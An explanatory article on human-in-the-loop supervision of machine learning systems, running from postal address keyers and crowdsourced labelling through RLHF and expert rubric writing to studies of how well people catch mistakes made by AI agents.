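# Human supervision of machine learning systems: a new kind of work, its automation, and its use as human computation

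## What is human-in-the-loop supervision, and what is human computation?

Human-in-the-loop supervision is work in which a person trains, checks, approves, corrects or assists a machine learning system, a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Examples include a radiologist confirming what software has marked on a scan and a contractor grading a chatbot's answers before its release. In human computation, a related idea with its own history, people carry out a step of a computation that computers cannot yet do well, and the software assigns each person's work.

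The United States Postal Service has used a system with elements of both human-in-the-loop supervision and human computation since 1994. Its sorting machines photograph the address on a letter and try to read it. When a machine fails, the image goes to an office in Salt Lake City, where a clerk reads it on a screen and types a code that allows the letter to continue to its destination.

### How a system is built, and where people come in

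Building an address reader takes five steps: gathering data, labelling it, training, testing and release.

The engineers first need pictures of what the machine will have to read. One early collection for handwritten zip codes held 9,298 digits, all from real mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The choice of real mail mattered because a machine trained only on neat specimen digits would not encounter messy handwriting until it was sorting mail.

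A program learns very little from a picture of a digit until somebody says which digit it is. That judgement, attached to the picture, is called a label.

Training is the step that needs people least. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It takes in the brightness of each pixel in a picture and gives out ten scores, one per digit. For each picture, the training program compares the scores with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the labelled digit would score a little higher. After many passes through the collection, the scores mostly agree with the labels, including the wrong ones. If the labellers had marked many sevens as ones, the model would have learned to read sevens as ones.

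The engineers keep some pictures out of training and use them to test the model, because a model can do well on pictures it was trained on and badly on new ones. In the Buffalo collection, 7,291 of the digits were used for training and 2,007 for testing. The test pictures also need labels, so human judgement is used both to train the model and to measure how well it does.

Then somebody has to decide whether the error rate is low enough for release, and how confident the machine must be before it sorts a letter without a person checking. If the required confidence is too low, letters go to the wrong town, and if it is too high, clerks spend their time checking addresses the machine had read correctly.

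The clerks' work begins after release. The Postal Record (2022), the letter carriers' magazine, describes a "keyer" in Salt Lake City who handles an average of 879 images an hour, or one every 4.1 seconds. Most show bad handwriting or addresses in the wrong order, but some take more thought. One keyer got a letter addressed to the yellow house across from the gas station and next to the drugstore. It had a zip code, so the keyer sent it to that post office in the hope that somebody there would know the house.

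Far less of this work is now left to people. At the peak, 55 such centres employed about 32,000 keyers, who processed 19 billion images in 1997, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016). That is about 52 million a day. By 2024, the last centre received about 2.3 million images a day and employed about 730 people, according to USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). Better software caused much of this decline. The Postal Service's recognition software could encode 35 percent of images in 1996 and 90 percent in 2004, according to an article from the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR), and USPS says its machines could read about 99 percent of addresses by 2024. But people also wrote fewer letters by hand, so the fall in jobs doesn't reflect automation alone. The centre's manager told The Postal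 Record that once the machines took the easier mail, what was left took longer to decipher.

The labeller and the keyer both read bad handwriting, but the labeller does it before the system is released and the keyer does it while the system is in use. Training work is supervision before release, and includes writing examples, labelling, comparing answers and setting the standards for a grade. For a chatbot, it also includes writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. Operational supervision is supervision of a system in use, such as reviewing its output, approving its actions or helping it when it is stuck. One workforce can do both. The Salt Lake City keyers have tagged images for artificial intelligence as well as reading the handwriting on letters.

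### In, on and over the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" now covers nearly all of this. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply it to people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data, and they trace it to three older traditions. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it is a person who must authorise a grave action, and in machine learning, it is a user whose responses are used for further training.

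Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that "human in the loop" describes both an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly queries and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase's use to greenwashing, because it makes a decision system sound safe without any account of what the person does. The comparison is fair, since knowing that a human was "in the loop" tells you almost nothing about whether that human could have changed the result.

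In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) distinguish three positions for a human supervisor. A supervisor in the loop approves each decision, one on the loop watches and intervenes on exceptions, and one over the loop sets the aims and reviews results in aggregate.

Baum and Laux distinguish more sharply between a person in the loop and a person on the loop by asking what happens if the person does nothing. When someone is in the loop, no output takes effect without them. When someone is on the loop, the system runs by default, and the person can stop or change what it does. An older scale of automation places these arrangements one level apart. At the first level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the next, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. If the supervisor is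 away, the computer acts only at the second of these levels.

| Position | What the person does | If the person does nothing | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each decision | No decision takes effect | Rubber-stamping when volume is high |
| On the loop | Watches, intervenes on exceptions | The decision takes effect | Attention fades |
| Over the loop | Sets aims, reviews aggregate results | Decisions keep taking effect until the next review | Harm to individuals shows up late |

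A hospital can need all three. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a radiology tool. The radiologist spots a false finding and changes the report, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns of error across many cases, and a governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients. The committee is over the loop, and the safety officer is somewhere between on and over the loop. The radiologist is in the loop if no report can go out without a signature, however routine the signing has become, and on the loop if reports can go out unsigned.

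One person can also hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a driver who must confirm each lane change (in the loop) and may overrule the route the car picks (on the loop). Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to intervene, but the driver may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count this as a form of being on the loop, though in the three-way scheme it is closer to being over the loop.

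Writers do not agree on the labels. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), following the European Union, uses "human-in-command" for ultimate authority over a system and reserves "on the loop" for low-risk applications. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts Baum and Laux's view that oversight, in the strict sense, is done from on the loop. "Human-in-the-loop supervision", as a name for a kind of work, is broader and covers all three positions.

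The scheme is harder to apply to newer systems. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as editing files or running commands. Darapaneni and colleagues hold that approving each action of an agent on a long task is "impossible by construction". That seems too strong for current products, since many agents do stop and ask. The problem, which Mitchell and colleagues describe, is that users approve prompt after prompt until they no longer look closely at what they are approving.

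### Human computation

"Computer" was once a job, and in 1950 Alan Turing explained digital computers as machines meant to carry out any operation that a human computer could do. In the modern idea of human computation, people do the steps that a machine cannot. The term in this sense goes back to Luis von Ahn's 2005 doctoral thesis, which defined it as "utilizing human processing power to solve problems that computers cannot yet solve".

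His best-known example is the ESP Game, an image-labelling game. Two players in different places see the same picture and type words for it, and a word becomes a label only if both type it. The players cannot confer and have little besides the picture to guide them, so a match is decent evidence that the word fits. People played for fun, and the labels made pictures searchable. A later system, reCAPTCHA, used the distorted words that websites show visitors to keep out automated programs. It showed words that text-recognition software had failed to read in old books and newspapers, and visitors transcribed them while logging in.

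Amazon turned the idea into a marketplace when it launched Mechanical Turk in 2005. It had first built the service to help label data on its own store (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026). The name came from an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside, and the slogan was "artificial artificial intelligence". Programmers could use software to post thousands of small tasks, at a few cents each, and collect the answers. Amazon advertised "human intelligence through an API" (an API is an interface through which one program calls on another).

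Quinn and Bederson (2011) reviewed existing definitions of human computation in *Human Computation* and found two shared conditions. The problem must fit the general form of a computation, which means computers might one day solve it, and the computational system or process must direct what the person does.

The conditions exclude Wikipedia, mainly because its contributors choose which articles to write, and choosing tasks is not part of a computer's job. They also exclude Google's early ranking of web pages, which drew on links people had made, because the system did not direct anyone to make those links. A website where users bred graphical patterns by picking the ones they liked probably fails the first condition, since the choices were a matter of taste. This last exclusion makes the condition hard to apply to AI training, where people often say which of two answers they prefer. Some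 of those judgements have a right answer that a computer might eventually find, while others only record what somebody wants.

Crowdsourcing differs from human computation, although people often confuse the two. The journalist Jeff Howe coined the word to mean taking a job that an employee would normally do and offering it to a large, undefined group in an open call. Quinn and Bederson summarize the difference by saying that human computation replaces computers with people, while crowdsourcing replaces regular workers with members of the public. Mechanical Turk often did both. The postal keyers, who were already at work eleven years before von Ahn's thesis, do human computation without crowdsourcing. They are employees with shifts and a union, and they do a step that the reading machine could not do, on images that the system sends them.

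The first condition also depends on when it is applied, because "might one day be solved by computers" is a forecast, and for many small tasks it has come true. A 2023 study cited by The Next Web found that up to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI models to do the tasks. Amazon tried in 2018 to recast the service as a tool for labelling AI training data, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* (2026), and in August 2026 it announced that the service would close on 30 September.

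### Who directs whom

A supervisor directs the machine, whereas in human computation the machine directs the person. Engineers wrote the rules, but the software applies them and determines which item comes up next and what form the answer must take. A keyer, for example, takes whichever image appears. Cheryl Robertson, a group leader at the Salt Lake City centre, says the goal for a fully trained keyer is 7,150 keystrokes an hour. The job gives keyers no way to change how the sorting machine reads. A supervisor typically has the authority to influence what the system does, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* includes that authority in its definition of human oversight.

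Many real jobs combine supervision and human computation. In active learning, a method for reducing the number of labels needed, the model's calculations determine which examples would improve it most, and people label those. Their labels shape what the model later does, but they don't choose which examples they see. Someone using a coding agent is a supervisor because they set the goal and can refuse any step. But the software controls when approval requests appear and how much of the work they show, so the user's work can still be much like a keyer's.

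Supervision might itself be partly automated, with AI doing some of the labelling, grading and approving. For any such job, we can ask which parts, and how much of the work, a machine could take over.

The other question is when people should remain a component of the system. When the Salt Lake City centre opened, The Salt Lake Tribune reported that it was expected to operate for ten years, but it has now operated for more than thirty. Canada Post once sent representatives to see how the centre worked, but chose to require its customers to print their addresses instead.

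## What do people do when they train and grade AI models?

The people who train AI models still label things, but they also choose between answers, write ideal ones, draw up marking schemes and invent whole companies for agents to practise in. Labels suit tasks with one right answer, such as identifying a handwritten seven, which anyone who can read can do. Most of what people now ask of AI models, such as legal advice, a budget or an advertisement, has no single right answer.

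Labs find many of these people through middlemen. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the platforms that supply professionals to companies such as OpenAI and Meta.

### Tags, comparisons and ideal answers

Tagging requires the least of the worker. Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next*, a report for New York Magazine and The Verge in which most of them appear under pseudonyms. One of them, a former online tutor called Ernest, listened to minute-long clips of conversation at a tenth of normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped speaking. He didn't know what the work was for, but assumed he was helping a chatbot hold a more natural conversation. His marks are labels, used in training in the same way as the labels on the Buffalo digits. Employers usually check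 this kind of work by giving the same clip to several people, or by mixing in clips whose answers they already know.

Comparing two answers takes more judgement. The worker sees a prompt, which is what a user typed, and a model's two answers to it. They pick the better one, and may have to give a reason or say how much better it is. Employers often judge the worker by how many other people make the same choice.

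One choice between two answers teaches a model very little, so developers collect many thousands and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score. If answer A scores higher than answer B by d, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is usually calculated as 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent when d is 1, and 95 percent when d is 3. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit people's choices. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

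The chatbot learns to meet whatever standard graders used to choose between answers. A grader with five minutes and no legal training tends to pick the contract clause that reads better, so the chatbot learns to write clauses that read well.

Writing an ideal answer, or "golden output", is slower. The worker reads the prompt and writes the answer the chatbot should have produced. Some workers also write a "reasoning trace", which sets out every step towards the answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. A reviewer checks that the answer is correct and complete. In training, the model predicts the ideal answer one word or part of a word at a time, and the label for each prediction is what the worker wrote next.

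Writing ideal answers gets expensive for professional work. For *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), investment bankers completed 100 tasks of the kind that junior bankers do. The average task took five hours and the longest took 21. An ideal answer shows the model only one good way of doing the job. It doesn't show how good the model's own attempts are, so a person or a machine has to grade those.

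### Why the work moved to professionals

For computer code, the grader can be another program. A developer who wants a function that sorts lists can write a test that checks whether 3, 1, 2 comes back as 1, 2, 3. A model can then make thousands of attempts, and training makes it more likely to produce code like the attempts that pass, without anyone reading them.

Dzieza reports that around the start of 2025, people in the industry began to worry that progress was levelling off. Training on human grades had produced chatbots that were good at sounding smart but too unreliable to be useful. Software engineering was the exception, because automatic tests let models get better at it by trial and error.

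A financial analysis or an advertisement can't be run like a program to test whether it is good, so AI companies began paying professionals, billions of dollars in total, to write down what good work in their fields consists of. A senior banker can tell at a glance that a presentation is weak, and a rubric breaks that judgment into a list of yes-or-no questions. A person, or increasingly another model, can then use the rubric to grade any number of attempts.

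Anyone could find mistakes in an early chatbot's answers, but as the models improved, labs also needed people who could still find them. A lab learns little from tasks that its model already does well, so many projects now ask for "stumpers", requests that make the model fail. One of Dzieza's interviewees, who has a master's degree in linguistics, used to submit three or four rubrics a week. By late 2025 the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and he was lucky to submit one a week.

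Cheaper work has continued alongside the expert work. Mercor advertises its professionals, but Dzieza found that about 5,000 people had tagged Instagram videos for Meta on one of its projects.

### Writing a rubric

Labs keep their training rubrics private, but the companies that sell this kind of work have published some rubrics as tests for models. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,100 legal and financial questions from the data company Scale AI. Professionals wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question. Each criterion had to be correct, test only one thing, and contain everything a grader needed to mark it true or false. Together, the criteria had to cover everything in a perfect answer without overlapping.

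Every criterion in PRBench has a weight between −10 and +10. Weights of 8 or more are for essential things, and weights of 1 to 3 are for helpful extras. Negative weights are for faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. OpenAI's medical test, HealthBench, has a similar format, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025).

Suppose a bakery owner asks a chatbot whether to buy a new oven for £24,000. The oven would save her £6,000 a year in energy, but it needs a service contract that costs £1,000 a year.

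The expert's ideal answer is that the oven saves £5,000 a year (£6,000 less £1,000), so it takes 4.8 years to pay for itself. It is worth buying if it will last well beyond that, and she should ask the seller how long it is likely to last. If she borrows the money, interest will lengthen the payback time.

The chatbot answers that £24,000 divided by £6,000 is four years. It adds that ovens like this last 15 years, so she will gain much more than she spends, although interest on a loan would lengthen the payback period.

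| Criterion (illustration) | Weight | Does the chatbot's answer meet it? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the oven takes 4.8 years, or just under five, to pay for itself | +10 | No | 0 |
| Compares the time the oven takes to pay for itself with how long it will last | +6 | Yes | +6 |
| Shows the calculation | +4 | Yes | +4 |
| States that interest on a loan would lengthen the wait | +3 | Yes | +3 |
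| Gives a fact about the oven that is not in the question, with no source | −5 | Yes, the 15 years | −5 |

The ideal answer gets all 23 points and the chatbot's answer gets 8, or 35 percent. The chatbot's answer reads well and its division is right, but it fails on the main point because it leaves out the service contract, which a hurried reader could easily miss.

Adding a sixth criterion for subtracting the £1,000 would break the rule against overlap, because an answer that left out the contract would lose marks twice for one mistake.

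"Shows the calculation" is also a poor criterion. One grader might accept any calculation, while another might reject this one because it is wrong. The second grader would give 4 points out of 23, or 17 percent, which is half the first grader's score. *FinProBench* (2026), a test for financial agents, checks for this problem by having two independent evaluators score the same work. It rewords or removes criteria they often disagree on. It also checks that the rubric can tell a professional's work from a deliberately worsened version. In the bakery rubric, changing the criterion to "States the price and the yearly saving used in the calculation" would probably settle the disagreement.

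The score also depends on how the marks are added up. Lau and colleagues use only positive weights, and compute

score = 100 × (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all criteria).

Without the negative criterion, the chatbot's answer would get 13 out of 23, or 57 percent. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), Mercor's test for agents in banking, consulting and law, uses only essential criteria, and an answer that misses any of them fails. The chatbot's answer would score zero under that rule.

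Partial marks have an advantage in training. Suppose the model tries the bakery question again, makes the same mistakes, and also leaves out the interest. Under pass-or-fail marking, both attempts get zero, so training doesn't make either kind of answer more likely than the other. With the full rubric, the first attempt gets 35 percent and the second 22 percent, so training makes answers like the first more likely. Vidgen and colleagues rank agents by pass-or-fail, but they note that the percentage of criteria passed can be more informative for training because it rewards partial progress.

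Rubrics vary widely in length. They average about four criteria in APEX-Agents and 150 in BankerToolBench, because a spreadsheet or slide deck can go wrong in many ways. Most tasks in *Xpertbench* (2026) have 15 to 40 criteria. A model drafts each Xpertbench rubric and an expert finishes it. At least one other expert in the field then reviews it, and senior experts spot-check about 30 percent of the tasks.

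Experts seem to agree more readily on what a good answer needs than on whether a particular answer has it. In PRBench, independent experts endorsed the criteria 93.9 percent of the time, but pairs of experts who marked the same answers scored only 0.59 on a scale of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two figures measure different things, and it is easy to approve a criterion someone else wrote, but 0.59 is still low for criteria that are supposed to be objective. The bankers in BankerToolBench did better, scoring between 0.69 and 0.82 on the same scale and agreeing 84.6 percent of the time.

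Even a long rubric can miss something that matters, and a model trained on it isn't rewarded for learning what was left out. Lau and colleagues warn that work scoring above 95 can still be unfit to send to a client. When they separately asked bankers to rate the models' work without the rubric, the bankers judged none of it ready to send as it was.

### One project, from recruitment to cancellation

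Dzieza follows a worker called Katya through a project of this kind. She had gone from freelance journalism to content marketing, where AI then automated much of the work. A LinkedIn post about copywriting jobs led her to Mercor, which asked her to do an on-camera interview with an AI called Melvin. She thought it looked extremely suspicious and closed the tab. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she got a message inviting her to apply, and this time she did. Melvin was a disembodied male voice that asked specific questions about her résumé.

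After another few weeks, Mercor offered her a job. She had to sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

Katya joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already writing. They made up chatbot prompts, wrote the ideal response to each, and then wrote a detailed checklist of what made that response ideal. Each task took several hours. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client", and Katya didn't know whose model she was training or what the project was for. She liked the work and said it was "like having a real job".

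Finished tasks went to other workers for review. For PRBench, for example, a second expert read the prompt and the rubric, edited them and sent comments to the author, and software checked whether the criteria followed the rules.

Two days after Katya started, the project stopped without warning. A few days later, a supervisor came into the channel to announce its cancellation.

Work often stops like this because of how labs buy data. If a lab finds that its model is weak at chemistry, it orders a batch of chemistry tasks from a company like Mercor, which recruits chemists. Once they have written enough, the work pauses while the lab tests how the batch affects the model. The lab may then ask for more, want only organic chemists, or go to another supplier. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, who first heard of the work in a Facebook group for Writers Guild members, describes the same pattern in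 *I Work in Hollywood*. According to the extract in Longreads, four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026.

Katya later got a project almost identical to the one she had enjoyed, except that she now also had to stump the model, with no extra time. Time pressure like this can spoil the data. A retail specialist who was writing stumpers had her target time cut from eight hours a task to five, and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request that they couldn't answer. Data companies forbid this because their customers are paying for human expertise, and the monitoring software is meant to prevent it.

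### Practice tasks for agents and robots

An agent needs somewhere to work as well as a rubric for its results. Mercor calls making such places "world-building", and Vidgen and colleagues describe how experts did it for APEX-Agents. Each world started with a project, such as a team of consultants helping a wellness company plan its expansion over five years. Each expert took a role, such as partner or analyst, and one played the client. For five to ten days they emailed each other, did research and produced spreadsheets, reports and slide decks, as they would for a real client. The experts built 33 worlds this way, with an average of 166 files each.

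Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could do only with the files and software in its world. In one of the shorter tasks, the agent has to work out a company's price-to-earnings ratio by taking the share price from one file and dividing it by the earnings from another. The experts tried their tasks on leading agents and kept revising the tasks to make them harder. They also wrote an ideal output for each task and marked it against their own rubric to check that a correct answer would pass.

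One worker told Dzieza about spending several 16-hour days writing documents for an imaginary business. Another team then used the documents to stump a model and wrote new rubrics for the tasks the model failed.

In training, an agent attempts the same task many times inside its world. Each attempt is scored against the rubric, and training makes the actions in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. One world can supply many tasks (each world in APEX-Agents has 8 to 20), which helps justify the days experts spend building it.

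Robots also need demonstrations, and there is far less recorded robot movement than text. To record a demonstration, a worker might guide a pair of robot arms through folding a towel, using hand-held controllers or a second pair of arms that the robot copies. The recording pairs the robot's camera images with the movement the worker made at each moment. A model then learns to predict the movement from the images, much as a chatbot learns to predict the words of an ideal answer. Employers can judge the worker on whether the towel ends up folded and how smooth the movement was.

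A robot trained only on perfect demonstrations may be unable to recover from a small mistake, because its training data doesn't show what to do next. Workers therefore also demonstrate recoveries, such as picking up a towel that has slipped. This work requires dexterity and patience more than a degree, so it doesn't clearly belong at the top of a scale that runs from tagging to expert work.

### What the work demands, and what the hiring tests measure

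Rubric writers learned many of the skills they need in their old jobs. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes the work AI companies want done as editorial, such as judging whether a text is clear and accurate. Nieman Lab reports that a recruiter for Outlier approached Carla McCanna, a journalism graduate, for her writing skills. She had experience in research and fact-checking, but none in data work or machine learning.

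Training and grading AI models takes more than knowing a subject. A professional's standards are largely tacit, meaning that they can apply them without being able to state them. A rubric writer has to put those standards into words that a stranger could use, and then apply them consistently from day to day. They also have to notice errors in answers that look right, like the missing service contract, and this gets harder as models get better.

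Hiring tests measure subject knowledge best, mostly through credentials. PRBench's legal experts all had law degrees or the equivalent, and its finance experts needed a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. An interview like Melvin's can show whether somebody did the work on their résumé, but not whether they would mark 50 answers consistently.

Some projects also test people before letting them start. PRBench's experts had to pass a qualification assessment. The bankers who wrote tasks for BankerToolBench had to pass an assessment and complete training in rubrics, and reviewers needed further assessment and training. Tests like these can measure the other skills if candidates have to write a rubric or find the mistake in a plausible answer. Consistency is hard to measure in a short test, so employers have to check it on the job by giving the same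 work to two people.

Checking finished tasks matters even when the writers are very experienced. The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks had worked in their professions for almost 13 years on average. Other experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch, which revealed minor problems with the prompt, rubric or accompanying information in 10 percent of them. Those tasks took just under 1.4 hours on average, while the writers had expected 1.7.

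## What skills does supervising a working AI system need, and how well do people do it?

Most of the people who check a model's work once it is in use are professionals who took their jobs to do something else. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) draws on interviews that an MIT team conducted between 2023 and 2025 about the use of generative AI at more than twenty large companies in healthcare, finance, retail and manufacturing. It reports that workers across these industries did less of a task themselves and spent more time supervising software that did it. Most of the interviewees were managers, so the study is better evidence of what employers wanted from the new jobs than of what the jobs were like to do.

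The companies mostly wanted help with three problems. One was the bottleneck problem, in which near-routine tasks that take some skill pile up and keep experts from harder work. Doctors at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network, had faced a surge of online patient messages since the pandemic, and the network tried a tool that drafted replies for the doctors to edit.

The cafeteria problem arises when a document needs knowledge from people all over a company. It is named for the usual solution, which was to go to the cafeteria and find the right expert. An application for approval of a new drug is one such document. Drug companies had cut the time to prepare one after a clinical trial from as long as 12 months to about six. Bristol Myers Squibb hoped to cut it to three or four by having AI draft sections from its internal documents.

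The learning curve problem is the time a newcomer needs to become useful in a complicated field. At one insurer, staff follow long manuals when they go out to assess the risks of insuring a property. The insurer wanted them to be able to ask a chatbot their questions and rely less on senior colleagues.

The knowledge a supervisor needs depends on the task. A doctor knows what a good reply to a patient looks like and can check a draft quickly. Someone assembling a drug application has to judge text from many fields. Armstrong and Shah argue that a novice could do this job with the help of trusted human experts but not with AI, because the novice couldn't tell when the AI was wrong. Supervision is also difficult for people who use AI while learning a subject, because they turn to the tool for knowledge they lack and would need that knowledge to check its answers.

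Supervisory jobs also vary widely in quality. Operators of nuclear plants and aerospace systems do intense, well-paid work that most people consider interesting. Factory workers who mind automated machines often earn less, and employers struggle to fill their jobs. Armstrong and Shah see a similar range emerging in work with generative AI, from tedious review of generated text to skilled interpretation and troubleshooting. They found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required, and concluded that employers have a lot of influence over which kind of job they create.

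### Supervisory control and the ironies of automation

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. In a chemical plant without automation, an operator reads the temperature, turns a valve, checks the result and turns it again. With automation, a controller turns the valve, and the operator sets the target temperature, watches the displays and steps in if something goes wrong. Pilots began to make this change with the early autopilots of the 1950s, and machinists made it when computer programs began to control milling machines.

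In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that the supervisor's job can be harder than the one it replaced, though it looks easier. Bainbridge reasoned that engineers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, including the job of taking over when the automation fails.

Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, but the automation has removed that practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Something has usually gone wrong by the time an operator takes over, so the operator must take unusual actions that require more skill than average.

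Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, for which classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have them.

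An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running. A supervisor who has to act within seconds has no time to prepare this way.

Watching for trouble is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Having operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

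Bainbridge's last difficulty arises when a machine makes better decisions than its supervisor. If a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the supervisor can't check its decisions by working them out independently. They can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

Later research supports the claim that unused skills fade. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a review which found that they decay faster for cognitive tasks than for physical ones. It also cites a study which found that airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their manual control better than the thinking that manual flight requires. These findings are unwelcome for office work, because supervising a chatbot or an agent consists almost entirely of thinking.

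Not all of Bainbridge's argument about control rooms applies to office work. A lawyer checking a draft contract can safely take an afternoon over it. But the lawyer still loses practice at drafting and has trouble judging work that may be better than their own. Agents also bring back some of the time pressure, because when one stops halfway through a long task and needs help, its user has to work out quickly what it has been doing.

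### The skills a supervisor needs

Supervising an AI system most obviously requires knowledge of the field, because a current model's wrong answer is usually as well written as a right one. General competence isn't enough. Mitchell and colleagues point out that experts also rely on AI too much, especially slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced software developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

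A supervisor also has to keep track of what the system is doing, which researchers call situational awareness. For a coding agent, this means knowing which files it has changed, what it has assumed and which steps failed.

Supervisors also need calibrated trust, which means relying on a system more where it is reliable and less where it isn't. Suppose a tool drafts 100 letters and gets 95 right. A supervisor who signs them all unread is right 95 times and could easily conclude that their trust is well placed, while rewriting all 100 saves no time. A supervisor with calibrated trust skims most of the letters and carefully checks the 20 or so of the kind the tool tends to get wrong, which should include most of the five bad ones.

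People can trust a system too much in two related ways. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes complacency as generally expecting the technology to work without knowing whether it will. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the machine's output without checking it enough.

After noticing a problem, the supervisor must diagnose it by finding out what went wrong and what else it affected.

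Saying what you want is the skill with the least precedent in control-room work. A plant operator sets a target temperature, which the controller doesn't have to interpret. Someone who asks an agent only to buy museum tickets hasn't specified the day, the budget or whether a third-party seller is acceptable. The agent fills these gaps with assumptions, and the supervisor can't judge the result without knowing them.

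### How well people catch mistakes

Psychologists had measured automation bias long before generative AI. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) put people in a simulated cockpit. Some had only the instruments, while others also had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. People with the computer missed events that it failed to point out, and followed some recommendations that contradicted their training and the instruments, which were always right. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

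The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cites a much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), in which Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. This is worrying because in ordinary workplaces the person who finds a mistake usually has to fix it. People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did, and those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

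The best-known summary of the older evidence is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. For example, a person might get 70 percent right alone, an AI 80 percent and the pair 75 percent, which is better than the person but worse than the AI. The pair tended to beat the person alone when the person was the stronger partner, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Those experiments predate today's agents, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites newer studies in which people working with agents did better than agents alone. The findings are compatible because the agents in the newer studies still made many mistakes that a person could correct. As AI improves, it is more often the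 stronger partner.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, from the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, studied whether people can find an agent's mistakes from the record it leaves. Their agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser for the user. It lists its plan and each action, with summaries and screenshots, and asks permission before doing anything irreversible.

In the first of three studies, twelve employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had also assumed the family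 lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and said this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a more controlled test on programming. Each of 36 people used a coding agent for six small Python tasks. On two tasks the agent's code was correct. On two it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. On the other two it had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement without failing the checks. In one task, for example, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges and treat approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

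People readily dealt with the visible errors. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, a miss rate (the share of bad cases that a checker lets through) of 61 percent. On the easiest task, 75 percent of people fixed the defect, and on the hardest, 8 percent did.

In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a defect (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A system that relies on people to ask for a second opinion when they are unsure may therefore fail to catch such misses.

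People had some sense of how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point higher, out of five, on the task where they caught it. Participants spent 62 percent of their time not typing in tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43 percent where they missed it. They were probably reading and thinking during these pauses, though an employer who measured keyboard activity could mistake this for idleness.

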